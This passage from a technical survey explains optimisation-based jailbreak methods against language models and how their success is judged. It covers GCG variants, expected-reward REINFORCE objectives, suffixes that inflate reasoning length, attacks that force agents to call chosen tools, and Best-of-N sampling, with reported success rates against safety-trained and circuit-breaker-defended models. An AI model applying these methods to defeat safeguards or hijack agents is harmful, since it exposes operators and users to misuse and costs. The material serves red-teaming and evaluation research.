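A phrase chosen in advance can't reflect how the model's responses change as the suffix improves, so TAO-Attack uses a two-stage loss. This method, by Xu and colleagues, ranks token swaps by direction before distance. The first stage forces an opening phrase. Once the model's output is close enough to that phrase, the second stage penalises continuations that only look compliant. If the model then refuses for several steps in a row, the search returns to the first stage.

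*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) optimises embeddings towards a target written for the particular request. If that fails, it starts again with some structure added to the target, such as a heading for a list of steps. The paper describes these targets as scaffolds for the optimiser, not as text the model must repeat word for word.

In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) take their targets from the model under attack. In each round, they sample at least 30 responses to the current prompt, using a high temperature to make unusual responses more likely. GPT-4o scores the responses for harm, relevance, usefulness, coherence and lack of refusal. The first 20 tokens of the highest-scoring response become the target for up to ten optimisation steps, and then the sampling starts again.

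With the limerick chatbot, the best response in the first round might be an apology that happens to contain a rhyme. Optimising the input towards that response makes verse a little more common, so the next batch may include two lines of a limerick, and a later batch a whole one. Each target is much easier to reach than a phrase taken from outside the model's own responses, because the model already produces it fairly readily.

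Their method eventually succeeded on all 100 test requests for each of 40 open models, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It took 13.68 rounds on average, with model averages ranging from 1.59 on Llama-3.1-8B to 64.96 on GPT-OSS-20B. One request took 926 rounds. The perfect score is less impressive because there was no limit on rounds and a request counted as solved if any response produced along the way passed the test. The final suffix might therefore work only some of the time.

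They also compared methods on four models, with a limit of 300 optimisation steps. Their method averaged 98.8%, against 29.0% for AdvPrefix and 25.5% for GCG with the standard phrase. AdvPrefix scored only 25% on Llama-3-8B, less than half the rate in its own paper, which used 1,000 steps and different requests and judges. Such rates can rank methods within one experiment but are of little use for comparing results across experiments.

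### Imitating a less restricted model

Thompson and Sklar proposed another fix in 2024, which sets a target for every token of the response. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the search still forces the word "Sure" at the start, but for the rest of the response it aims to make the target model imitate an uncensored teacher model. It can match either the teacher's internal activations or its next-token probabilities.

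To match probabilities, the searcher takes a response $y$ written by the teacher and adds up the mismatch at each position:

$$\sum_i\sum_v q(v\mid y_{<i})\,\log\frac{q(v\mid y_{<i})}{p(v\mid x,\,y_{<i})}.$$

Here $q$ gives the teacher's probabilities, $p$ gives the target model's, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives several tokens equal probability, making any of them more likely under the target model lowers the loss. A fixed opening phrase is the special case in which the teacher puts all its probability on one token at each position. Each inner sum then reduces to $-\log p$ for that token, and the whole expression becomes the token-forcing loss.

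Zhu and colleagues see two difficulties with a richer teacher. A prompt influences a model much less than fine-tuning does, so there may be no prompt that reproduces the teacher's behaviour, in which case the loss stops falling. And if the teacher's responses vary widely, many must be sampled before the average mismatch is informative. Imitation is also a stricter goal than the searcher needs, because any mixture of limericks would count as success, including one quite unlike the teacher's.

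### Rewarding the behaviour itself

The last repair scores whole responses. A judge model reads a response $y$ and gives it a reward $R(y)$ between 0 and 1, and the search maximises the average reward over everything the model might say:

$$J(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}[R(y)]=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,R(y).$$

If the reward is 1 for a limerick and 0 for anything else, $J$ is the probability of getting a limerick, which is the quantity inside the oracle objective. If the judge is accurate, this objective is consistent, which is the property Tramèr and colleagues asked for in attacks on classifiers.

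Finding a gradient is difficult because the model picks each token at random. A tiny change to the prompt either leaves the chosen token the same or replaces it with a different one, so the reward for the resulting text doesn't change smoothly with the prompt. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that Williams published in 1992, avoids this problem by differentiating the probabilities of responses instead of the responses themselves.

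The reward for a given string does not depend on the suffix, because the judge sees the original request and the response. Only the probability changes:

$$\nabla J(x)=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p(y\mid x).$$

The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log p=\nabla p/p$, so $\nabla p$ can be replaced by $p\,\nabla\log p$:

$$\nabla J(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\big].$$

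The right-hand side is an average, which the searcher can estimate from samples. The searcher draws $K$ responses, computes the ordinary token-forcing gradient for each, weights each gradient by the reward for that response, and averages the results. The judge doesn't have to be differentiable, because it only has to return a number.

With rewards as weights, the search makes every response with a positive reward more likely, even a bad one. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from each reward fixes this without biasing the estimate, because probabilities always add up to 1:

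$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\big]=b\,\nabla\sum_y p(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Geisler and colleagues use a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each response with the average of the others:

$$w_i=R(y_i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j).$$

Suppose the limerick chatbot produces these four responses:

| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete limerick | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
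| Free verse | 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| An apology | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Two lines, then an apology | 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.13 |

The search looks for a suffix that makes the limerick more likely and the other three responses less likely, especially the plain apology. The two-line response has a negative weight only because the complete limerick scored much higher. If the limerick had scored 0, the two-line response would have had a weight of 0.17, and the search would have looked for a suffix that made it more likely.

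When all four responses are equally bad, every weight is zero, so the search has no direction. To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary fifth response with a reward of 0.1. Four rewards of 0 then give weights of −0.025, which push the search away from the model's current responses. Four rewards of 1 give weights of 0.225.

### Getting the first useful sample

At the start of an attack, a safety-trained model refuses nearly every time. If the behaviour has a probability of one in 10,000, only about one in 2,500 batches of four random responses will include it. Geisler and colleagues therefore choose most of the batch deliberately. It contains the affirmative phrase, extended into a longer response, along with the model's most likely response and one random response. Once the search finds a harmful response, they add a good example of one to the batch and keep it there. The original phrase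 always gets a reward of at least 0.5, so the search has a target on the first step.

This makes the estimate biased, and the weights also depend on which responses are in the batch. The researchers acknowledge their working loss is no longer strictly consistent, but they found it tracked progress well.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, showed exactly how expected reward relates to token forcing. Dividing the REINFORCE gradient by $J$ gives

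$$\nabla\log J(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \pi(y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,R(y)}{J(x)}.$$

So maximising expected reward amounts to forcing target strings, as long as the searcher draws the targets in proportion to their probability times their reward and redraws them whenever the prompt changes. Suppose the chatbot writes a complete limerick 1% of the time, with a reward of 0.9, and a two-line fragment 9% of the time, with a reward of 0.2. All other responses score 0. The products are 0.009 and 0.018, so a third of the targets should be limericks and two thirds fragments.

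The identity also explains why the earlier repairs helped. AdvPrefix selects phrases that are both likely and effective, which are the two factors in $\pi$, whereas a standard phrase is chosen without regard to either. In each round, Xiu and colleagues' method samples responses from the model and keeps the one with the best score, which is roughly equivalent to drawing from $\pi$ again.

### Results on small models

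Geisler and colleagues put the new objective into GCG and left the other settings unchanged. They tested it on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and counted only the model's most likely response to each.

| Model | Affirmative phrase | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

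Projected gradient descent improved less, from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

The most striking result was on a version of Llama 3 defended with circuit breakers, which act on the model's internal activations. GCG succeeded 2% of the time when it optimised for the affirmative phrase and 23% when it optimised for expected reward. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers replaced the phrase in the batch with harmful responses from earlier attacks on the undefended model. The 50% covers only the requests on which those earlier attacks had worked, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two figures. The defended model also tended to stutter late in its responses.

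The gains from using the reward and from aiming at better text differ between models. On ordinary Llama 3, an AdvPrefix phrase with the old loss reached 70%, almost the same as expected reward with the standard phrase, and combining the two gave 81%. On the circuit-breaker model, the AdvPrefix phrase alone reached only 14%, and adding expected reward raised this to 48%. A good fixed phrase may therefore be enough against a model with ordinary safety training, while the reward matters much more against a defence that standard phrases rarely get past.

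In tests on Llama 3, the researchers also added the responses to the batch one at a time. A random response and a longer version of the phrase barely changed the success rate, which stayed between 34% and 36%. Adding the harmful response found during the search raised it to 56%, and adding the model's most likely response raised it to 73%.

In one closely tracked attack, a randomly sampled response became harmful at step 7 of the search, and the most likely response became harmful at step 17. The affirmative phrase grew somewhat more likely until then, but less likely afterwards, because the search had found another way to produce the same behaviour.

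In these experiments, improving the score used to choose swaps helped more than improving the gradient used to shortlist them. Keeping GCG's original gradient for the shortlist and using expected reward only for the final choice gave most of the benefit. Even choosing among random swaps by expected reward beat standard GCG by a wide margin.

The new score takes more computing time, since the model has to generate responses and the judge has to evaluate them. On one high-end graphics processor, a step of standard GCG took 1.3 seconds. A step with expected reward took 2.6 seconds when the responses were short and harmless, and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Averaged over one set of runs, the method took 9.4 times as long as standard GCG. With equal computing time, it still had a higher success rate than standard GCG over most of the range tested on Llama 3.

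These models all have 2 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method would work on the strongest models of 2026. The GCG version also used the benchmark's own judge as its reward, so some of its successes may be responses that exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Making a model reason for too long

Some unwanted behaviours involve no forbidden text. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the operator pays for every token. An attacker can try to make this reasoning as long as possible to raise the operator's costs or slow down the service for other users. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) defines the score as the expected total number of tokens in the reasoning and the answer.

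Response length is much easier to judge than harm, because it only requires counting tokens. But it is no easier to differentiate, because the count is only available after the model has sampled its response. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses GCG to optimise three substitute losses together.

The first loss forces a long target response, which the researchers obtained by tuning a prompt until the model wrote at length. With targets of up to 3,000 tokens, most of the loss would come from words that the model can predict from the preceding text regardless of the prompt, so the researchers kept only the 1% of tokens whose probability depended most on the prompt. The second loss makes the model more likely to use words that often begin a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait". The third reduces the probability of the special markers that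 end the reasoning and the answer.

A ten-token suffix increased the average length of reasoning on school maths problems from 574 to 1,914 tokens for a small Llama-based model, and from 169 to 1,531 for a Qwen-based one. Accuracy also rose, from 70% to 92% and from 82% to 88% respectively. The test used only 50 problems, so the size of these gains is uncertain. But the answers clearly did not get worse, so a user who checked only the answers would have no reason to suspect an attack.

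Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, used a genetic algorithm, without gradients, to evolve questions that are incomplete or contradict themselves. Reasoning models tend to repeat the same reasoning when given such questions. On the MATH benchmark, outputs were up to 26.1 times the normal length.

### Tool calls and actions over many turns

An AI agent's behaviour includes the tools it calls and what it does with the results. The expected-reward objective extends easily to agents. In *Pair-Aware Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the reward applies to a complete trajectory $z$, meaning everything the agent writes and does during a task. If the reward is 1 when the agent takes the chosen action and 0 when it doesn't, the expected reward is the probability that the agent takes that action.

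A shop's search engine or a company database has no gradient that a searcher could use, but REINFORCE doesn't need one. Let $a_t$ be what the agent writes at step $t$, $o_t$ what the tool returns, and $h_t$ the history up to that point. The log-probability of the trajectory splits into two sums:

$$\log p(z\mid x)=\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid x,h_t)+\sum_t\log e(o_t\mid h_t,a_t),$$

where $e$ describes how the tools respond. If the tools react only to the agent's calls, and not to the suffix directly, the second sum has a derivative of zero. The searcher needs only the model's gradients for the text it wrote.

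Other attacks approximate steps that the gradient could not otherwise pass through. Geisler and colleagues describe earlier work by Wichers and colleagues that keeps each generated token as a soft mixture of possible tokens, so that the gradient can pass through the response and the judge. WebInject, an attack on agents that browse the web, uses a differentiable approximation of the step that turns a web page into an image. Attacks on classifiers used the same idea to defeat JPEG compression as a defence.

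A bigger problem for long tasks is that the reward comes at the end. REINFORCE gives the same weight to every step of a trajectory, including steps that made no difference, and a search may never produce a success to learn from. If a task takes ten decisions and the agent makes each one as the attacker wants half the time, it makes all ten that way in only one of 1,024 runs on average.

Rewards at each step can help, but their design matters. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) compared step rewards between 0 and 1 with step rewards between −1 and 0. The negative rewards led to a lower success rate, most noticeably on Qwen. A leave-one-out baseline subtracts the average of the other rewards from each reward, so with one, lowering every reward by 1 would have changed nothing.

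The newest gradient attacks on agents have gone back to forcing a string, though no longer at the start of the response. Suppose the attacker wants a shopping agent to call a tool named `order_teapot`. The name could come up at many points in the agent's reasoning, and forcing it as the first word would be unnatural. OPUR, the method in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, lets the agent run normally and then scores each point in its output by how nearly the model would have written the name there:

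$$r=\frac{m+\bar p}{L+1}.$$

$L$ is the number of tokens in the name, $m$ is the number of tokens before the first one that isn't the model's first choice, and $\bar p$ is the average probability of the tokens up to and including that one. If the name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and only the third isn't the model's first choice, the score is $(2+0.5)/4=0.625$.

The method samples promising points, favouring those with higher scores, and writes the name into copies of the output at those points. It then runs a GCG-style search for a suffix that makes the name likely in the best copies. After each step it runs the agent again, because the new suffix may have changed the agent's reasoning.

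On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents with tools, OPUR had a success rate of 75.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, 13 percentage points above the best version of UDora, the method OPUR builds on. With Ministral-8B, both methods succeeded 99.4% of the time. The target in these tests was the name of a single tool, which makes the problem more like forcing a classifier's label than steering an agent through a long plan. This probably accounts for some of the high success rates.

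*Pair-Aware Optimization* addresses a different weakness of gradient search, which improves only the text it starts from. It uses random sampling to find several promising strings for the first part of the attack text, then uses gradients to fit a second part to each one. It chooses between the finished pairs because the string that looks best at first may not be the best after refinement. The paper states its goal as expected reward, but both stages rank candidates by how close the model comes to producing a target string. Actual runs of the agent supply the surrounding text in which the gradient stage tries to force that string, and they show whether a finished pair succeeds.

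An outside attacker often sees much less. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), the attacker offers a tool and writes its description, hoping that an agent will choose it over legitimate tools that do the same job. The attacker sees only which tool the agent picks, with no probabilities or gradient, so a language model proposes descriptions and revises them until the agent selects the attacker's tool.

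## Deciding whether a search has succeeded

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes the label while staying within the pixel limit. Success is harder to judge for a language model's output, because readers may disagree about whether, for example, five lines that don't rhyme count as a limerick. Researchers use lists of phrases, judge models, scoring rubrics or human readers, and this choice can affect the reported success rate more than the choice of attack does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time by one judging method and 2.7% by another.

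### Matching refusal phrases

The 96.0% comes from the test that takes the least work. A program searches the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses that the chat model Vicuna gave to translated requests, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which the test counts as a success because a translation contains no apology.

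The test also makes the opposite mistake, because it counts a model that apologises and then complies as having refused. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried the test in *HarmBench* on responses that should have been easy to classify. It correctly classified 45.2% of those that opened with a refusal and then complied, and 28.2% of harmless paragraphs picked at random. Changing the number of tokens the model could generate also changed reported success rates by up to 30%, so results from papers with different limits aren't comparable.

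### Asking another model

A judge model classifies whether the response complies with the request. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, used the same judging question with different judge models. The reported success rate of one improved version of GCG was 6% with Qwen 3.5 9B as the judge and 88% with Gemma 4 12B. They reran the attack for each judge, so some of the difference may reflect a real change in how often the attack succeeded. They tested only small judges.

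Larger or specially trained judges do better. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4's verdicts, and it agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched the majority of three human readers on 96 of 100 responses. The readers agreed almost perfectly with each other, so the responses were probably easy to judge.

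Judges also make different kinds of mistakes. In the human checks reported in *MultiBreak* (2026), a GPT judge rarely flagged harmless responses but often disagreed with people, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged many harmless ones. Neither of two judges compared by Nguyen and colleagues was consistently stricter. For a story-based attack, one judge, a classifier, counted no successes in 150 cases, while the other counted 56. For translation attacks, the classifier counted 94 successes and the other judge counted four.

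*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited automated judges using 6,642 human labels. The responses all came from attacks on four open models, and one automated judge had already marked every one as harmful, but people rated 5,205 of them harmless. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better on average than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unaltered requests, and 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model. Taking a vote among the judges didn't help much, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

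High overall agreement can hide this weakness. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals, which a judge always recognises, and the judge is right about only 55 of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is still 95.5%. The audit left out most of the easy refusals, so it understates how often judges are right across a whole attack run, but the success rate depends mainly on the hard cases.

### Scoring how useful the answer is

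A response can avoid refusing and still be worthless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, give the judge a rubric. It decides whether the response is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the response is, each from 1 to 5:

$$\text{score}=(1-r)\,\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8}.$$

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an incoherent answer rated 1 on both scales.

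They compared this score with human ratings of 1,361 responses. The table shows their results beside HarmBench's agreement rates, which come from a different set of responses. Bias is the average amount by which a test overrates responses on a scale from 0 to 1, and error is its average distance from the human rating. PAIR is an attack in which one model rewrites prompts for another.

| Test | Agreement (HarmBench) | Bias (StrongREJECT) | Error (StrongREJECT) |
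|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Judge prompt from PAIR | 88.4% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench classifier | 93.2% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | – | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Each group's judge does best in that group's paper, as expected, since the group built it around its own definition of success. Phrase matching is bad even at ranking attacks. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the rubric.

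Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt as a success, even if its code has errors, because they want to measure a model's safety training separately from its ability. Souly and colleagues require a useful answer, and they found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, so refusals would not affect the results. The methods that worked best against refusals in other models tended to produce the least useful answers. The same methods also lowered GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. Counting attempts suits a developer who wants to know whether safety training withstood the attack, while usefulness is a better measure of what an attacker gains.

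A rubric's scores also depend on the model that applies it. When Davis and colleagues gave the StrongREJECT rubric to three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the average error on refusals was about 0.30, although every refusal should score 0. Their alternative shows the judge only the response and has it write the request that the response would answer. A model then compares this reconstruction with each of five decoys similar to the real request, and the attack succeeds if the reconstruction matches the real request better than the decoy does in most comparisons. If the chatbot wrote a recipe when asked for a limerick, the reconstruction would ask for a recipe and would not match the real request.

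This method's average error on refusals was at most 0.012, and the improved GCG's measured success rate ranged from 36% to 48% across the three judges, a much narrower range than before. But the method's error on responses that fully complied was 0.43, largely because many of them contained too little information about the original request. It would therefore be a poor way to certify that a model is safe.

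### Human readers

Researchers check all of these tests against human ratings, which are expensive to collect. Souly and colleagues spent their whole $2,500 budget on having five people rate each of those 1,361 responses. Raters may also lack expertise, and Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

Readers also need a definition of success. Mazeika and colleagues took several months to write theirs, adding rules as new cases came up. For example, they don't count vague or very short examples, or responses that merely discuss the behaviour. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance and instructions that would fail in practice as harmful, so its human labels measure something closer to the model's willingness to help than the usefulness of its response.

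For some behaviours, a program can check whether the search succeeded, so nobody has to read the model's output. If the attacker wants an AI agent to send a particular email, for example, the program can check whether the agent sent it. Rando and colleagues note that simulated environments already measure some prompt injections this way, though adding new tasks to them takes a lot of work.

### One response or a hundred

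Even a perfect judge can produce very different success rates from the same attack. Suppose a suffix makes the limerick chatbot write a limerick 2% of the time. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the chatbot gives the same apology every time and the success rate is 0%. With one random response it is 2%. If the tester draws $K$ independent responses and counts the attack as successful when any of them is a limerick, the rate is

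$$1-(1-p)^K,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on each try. With $p=0.02$ and $K=100$, this is 87%.

The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes has a 63% chance of making that mistake at least once in 100 harmless responses.

Nguyen and colleagues measured both effects on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. With one response per request, none succeeded by any test. With 100 responses per request, drawn at the default temperature of a popular program for running open models, the success rate rose to 100% by phrase matching, 80% by a fine-tuned classifier and 50% by a judge using the StrongREJECT rubric. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated the success rate at about 42%. This informal reading suggests that more than half of the apparent rise under phrase matching was spurious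 and that the rest was real.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks better. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses per request, while a fixed story template succeeded 32% of the time with one response. When both could use up to five responses, the template succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack did worse partly because it had one starting point instead of five.

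In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) treat repeated sampling as part of the attack and divide the computing budget between optimising the prompt and sampling more responses. Adding sampling to existing attacks raised success rates by up to 37%. They also found that many common optimisers had little effect on how harmful the outputs were. A fair test of an optimiser should therefore compare its prompts with the unaltered request, sampled the same number of times.

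Which rate matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone who can press "regenerate" a hundred times should expect roughly the 87% rate, but someone who hides an instruction in an email may get only one attempt.

### When the search optimises its own judge

A search that optimises a judge's score favours any response the judge scores highly, even by mistake. If the judge accepts any five-line response as a limerick, the search may settle on inputs that produce five-line apologies. The objective is then no longer consistent in Tramèr and colleagues' sense.

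Sampling many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one has the same effect without using gradients. One such attack, Best-of-N, tries each request up to 10,000 times with small random changes to the spelling. It had the highest reported success rate in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also rated harmful. For example, a reported rate of 90% becomes 22.5% if a quarter of the flagged responses are genuine. This correction is rough, since a request with several flagged responses is more likely to have at least one genuine success. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

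They also followed several attacks from start to finish and found that human ratings of harmfulness hardly rose during optimisation. This fits what Beyer and colleagues found about common optimisers.

The usual safeguard is to guide the search with one judge and score the results with another. HarmBench supplies a classifier for each role, built on different models, and forbids direct optimisation against the one used for final scores. The guiding classifier agrees with human labels 88.6% of the time. It also made 26 of the final classifier's 41 errors on hand-labelled responses, although Mazeika and colleagues consider the two different enough. Both classifiers will often misjudge the same response, so someone should still read a sample of the responses.

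Defences can also exploit a judge they share with the benchmark. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) filtered five models' responses with the same public scoring tool that a benchmark used to measure toxicity. Measured toxicity had ranged from 32% to 92.1%, and it fell to zero for all five models because the filter blocked exactly what the benchmark counted as toxic.

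### The Purple Problem

Kim and colleagues tested whether the vagueness of "harmful" explains all these difficulties by defining a response as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". Success is then as clear as when a classifier gives a wrong label, and any remaining failure must come from the way the defence enforces the rule.

Researchers tested three small chat models on questions that invite the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make. The original models avoided the word on 11% to 15% of test questions. After fine-tuning with the better of two methods, the models avoided it on every test question. The researchers then used GCG to find a suffix that would make the response begin with "Purple". With the suffix added, the fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

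The researchers next tried adversarial training, the defence that had held up best for image classifiers. They trained the models on prompts with such suffixes, and the retrained models resisted every new suffix found for the earlier versions. But when suffixes were optimised for the retrained models, those models avoided the word only 0% to 8.7% of the time. Training did make the search require more computation. For one model, the suffix grew from 20 tokens to 100 after fine-tuning and to 300 after adversarial training, and the search went from 100 steps to 2,300. Three defences that screen or alter the prompt did little better, succeeding at most 37.5% of the time against attacks designed for them.

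Checking the output worked for the word "purple", because a program can reject every response that contains it. Harmful behaviour has no such exact check. When Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier as an output filter, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions. A developer who relies on filtering outputs therefore still needs a good definition of harmful behaviour, even though the filter solves the problem of enforcing it.

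### GCG on models of different sizes

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three open models and scored the responses in two ways.

| Model | Parameters | Phrase matching | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | – | 4.0% |

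Phrase matching did not work on GPT-OSS, a reasoning model whose responses rarely contain the stock apologies. Success rates also depended on the type of request. With GPT-4o as the judge, harmful coding requests succeeded 63.4% of the time on Llama and 12.3% on GPT-OSS, well above the rates in the table for the standard set of harmful requests.

The choice of test also affected whether a new method looked like an improvement. Tan and colleagues tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix, to help it escape dead ends. On Llama, the success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured by phrase matching, but showed no clear change when judged by GPT-4o.

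Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, possibly because their loss is more complex. The evidence for this is weak. The three models come from different developers, so they differ in training as well as size, and the search was much smaller than usual, with 200 steps and 100 candidates per step. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families and found no link between size and robustness, though robustness differed a great deal between families. Xiu and colleagues' method, with no limit on rounds, did far better against the same model, so the 4.0% mostly reflects the limits of one short search.

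### Whether language models are the harder problem

In an ICML 2026 position paper, Rando and colleagues argue that problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier ones with classifiers. They fear that another decade of research may produce little progress.

Some researchers point out that it isn't clear what should count as an attack. A user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output but has found no real weakness. One reply is that researchers could have set artificial limits, such as a fixed number of added tokens, but chose to tackle the real problem instead. That may explain why the field lacks such limits, but it doesn't make the results easier to compare.

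"Never produce this" seems a simpler rule than "always label correctly" for a complete system that can check its own output exactly, but not for a model that has to follow the rule through its weights alone. In the Purple Problem, models trained to avoid a single forbidden word still produced it, so the many forms that dangerous knowledge can take are only part of the difficulty of enforcing the rule. Some researchers hope to detect forbidden behaviour in a model's internal activations, whatever the wording. Rando and colleagues respond that later attacks defeated similar detectors for adversarial images.

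Some researchers argue that these problems are harder to solve for language models than for classifiers because safety has no formal loss function, and that people still find worse failures than optimisers do. The expected-reward objective partly addresses the lack of a loss function, but the difficulty of defining safety remains in the design of the judge. Some classifier defences come with a proof that no change within the limit can alter the label, but nobody has an equivalent for unrestricted text.

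Judges' errors make evaluation less reliable, and silent updates to commercial models can make an experiment impossible to repeat. A defence that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score, so testers also have to measure usefulness, which is just as hard to define. Rando and colleagues accept the optimists' view that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case, which matters more as models become more capable. They also agree that several layers of safeguards protect users, but doubt that this is enough, because the layers' complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing them properly.

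Some researchers recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. If the aim is to expose a real danger, a fuzzy definition of harm may be good enough. Scientific work, they say, should use small, formal problems that everyone can measure in the same way, as image research once did by limiting how much an attack could change the pixels.

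## Searching without gradients

GCG uses its gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then tests each candidate on the model. A search can therefore work without gradients if there is another way to tell better inputs from worse ones. Outsiders often have to search this way because many companies don't release the weights of their strongest models. Some gradient-free methods still change individual tokens, while others rewrite whole prompts.

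| Approach | What the searcher observes | Inputs it finds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token changes | Token probabilities | Mostly gibberish | Many model runs for each input |
| Repeated sampling | Responses and a judge's verdict on each | The original request, slightly garbled | Up to thousands of responses per request |
| A language model as attacker | Responses, sometimes with a score | Readable messages | Tens to hundreds of queries, plus running the attacker |
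| An investigator agent | Probabilities or a judge's scores during training | Readable prompts | Training, then a few tries per target |

### Changing tokens at random

Random search changes a token or two, measures the score and keeps the change if the score improves. The six-word toy model allowed only ten possible swaps, so a random search would soon have found "sky cup". A real suffix allows hundreds of thousands, so a gradient that narrows these down should save a lot of time.

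Using gradients seems to save less time than one might expect. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, built a random search called RAILS that reads only the model's logits. It had success rates near 100% on several open models, matching gradient-based methods. RAILS also uses a different loss, which requires an exact match from the first token of the target onwards. Each term of the usual token-forcing loss assumes that the model has already produced the earlier target tokens, so a suffix can lower the loss by making the ninth token more likely while the model still gets the first one wrong. Because RAILS changes the loss as well as removing gradients, the result shows that a search can succeed without gradients but not how much time a gradient would have saved.

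The scoring is essential, however. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tested suffixes made of random tokens, with no search at all. These did far worse than searched suffixes in every setting where the paper's own search worked.

*Claudini* compared gradient-based and gradient-free methods on random ten-token targets, and the leading methods all used gradients. Rando and colleagues therefore go too far, for exact strings, when they describe discrete optimisation over text as extremely inefficient and close to random search. When the target is a whole behaviour, however, a better way to score candidate swaps can matter more than a better way to shortlist them, which is why choosing among random swaps by expected reward beat standard GCG.

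### Many tries at the same request

Best-of-N samples repeatedly. After each harmless response, it goes back to the original request and makes a new set of random changes instead of improving the last version. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 159 HarmBench requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 0.6% with a single unaltered request, 41% with up to 100 altered versions, and 78% with up to 10,000. On GPT-4o, a run with up to 100 versions cost $9 and had a success rate of 50%. The method also worked with images and speech, using changes such as different fonts or background noise.

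Hughes and colleagues read every response their automated judge had flagged, which should have removed many of the false successes that tend to accumulate with repeated sampling. They still counted incomplete answers as successes if the information was relevant.

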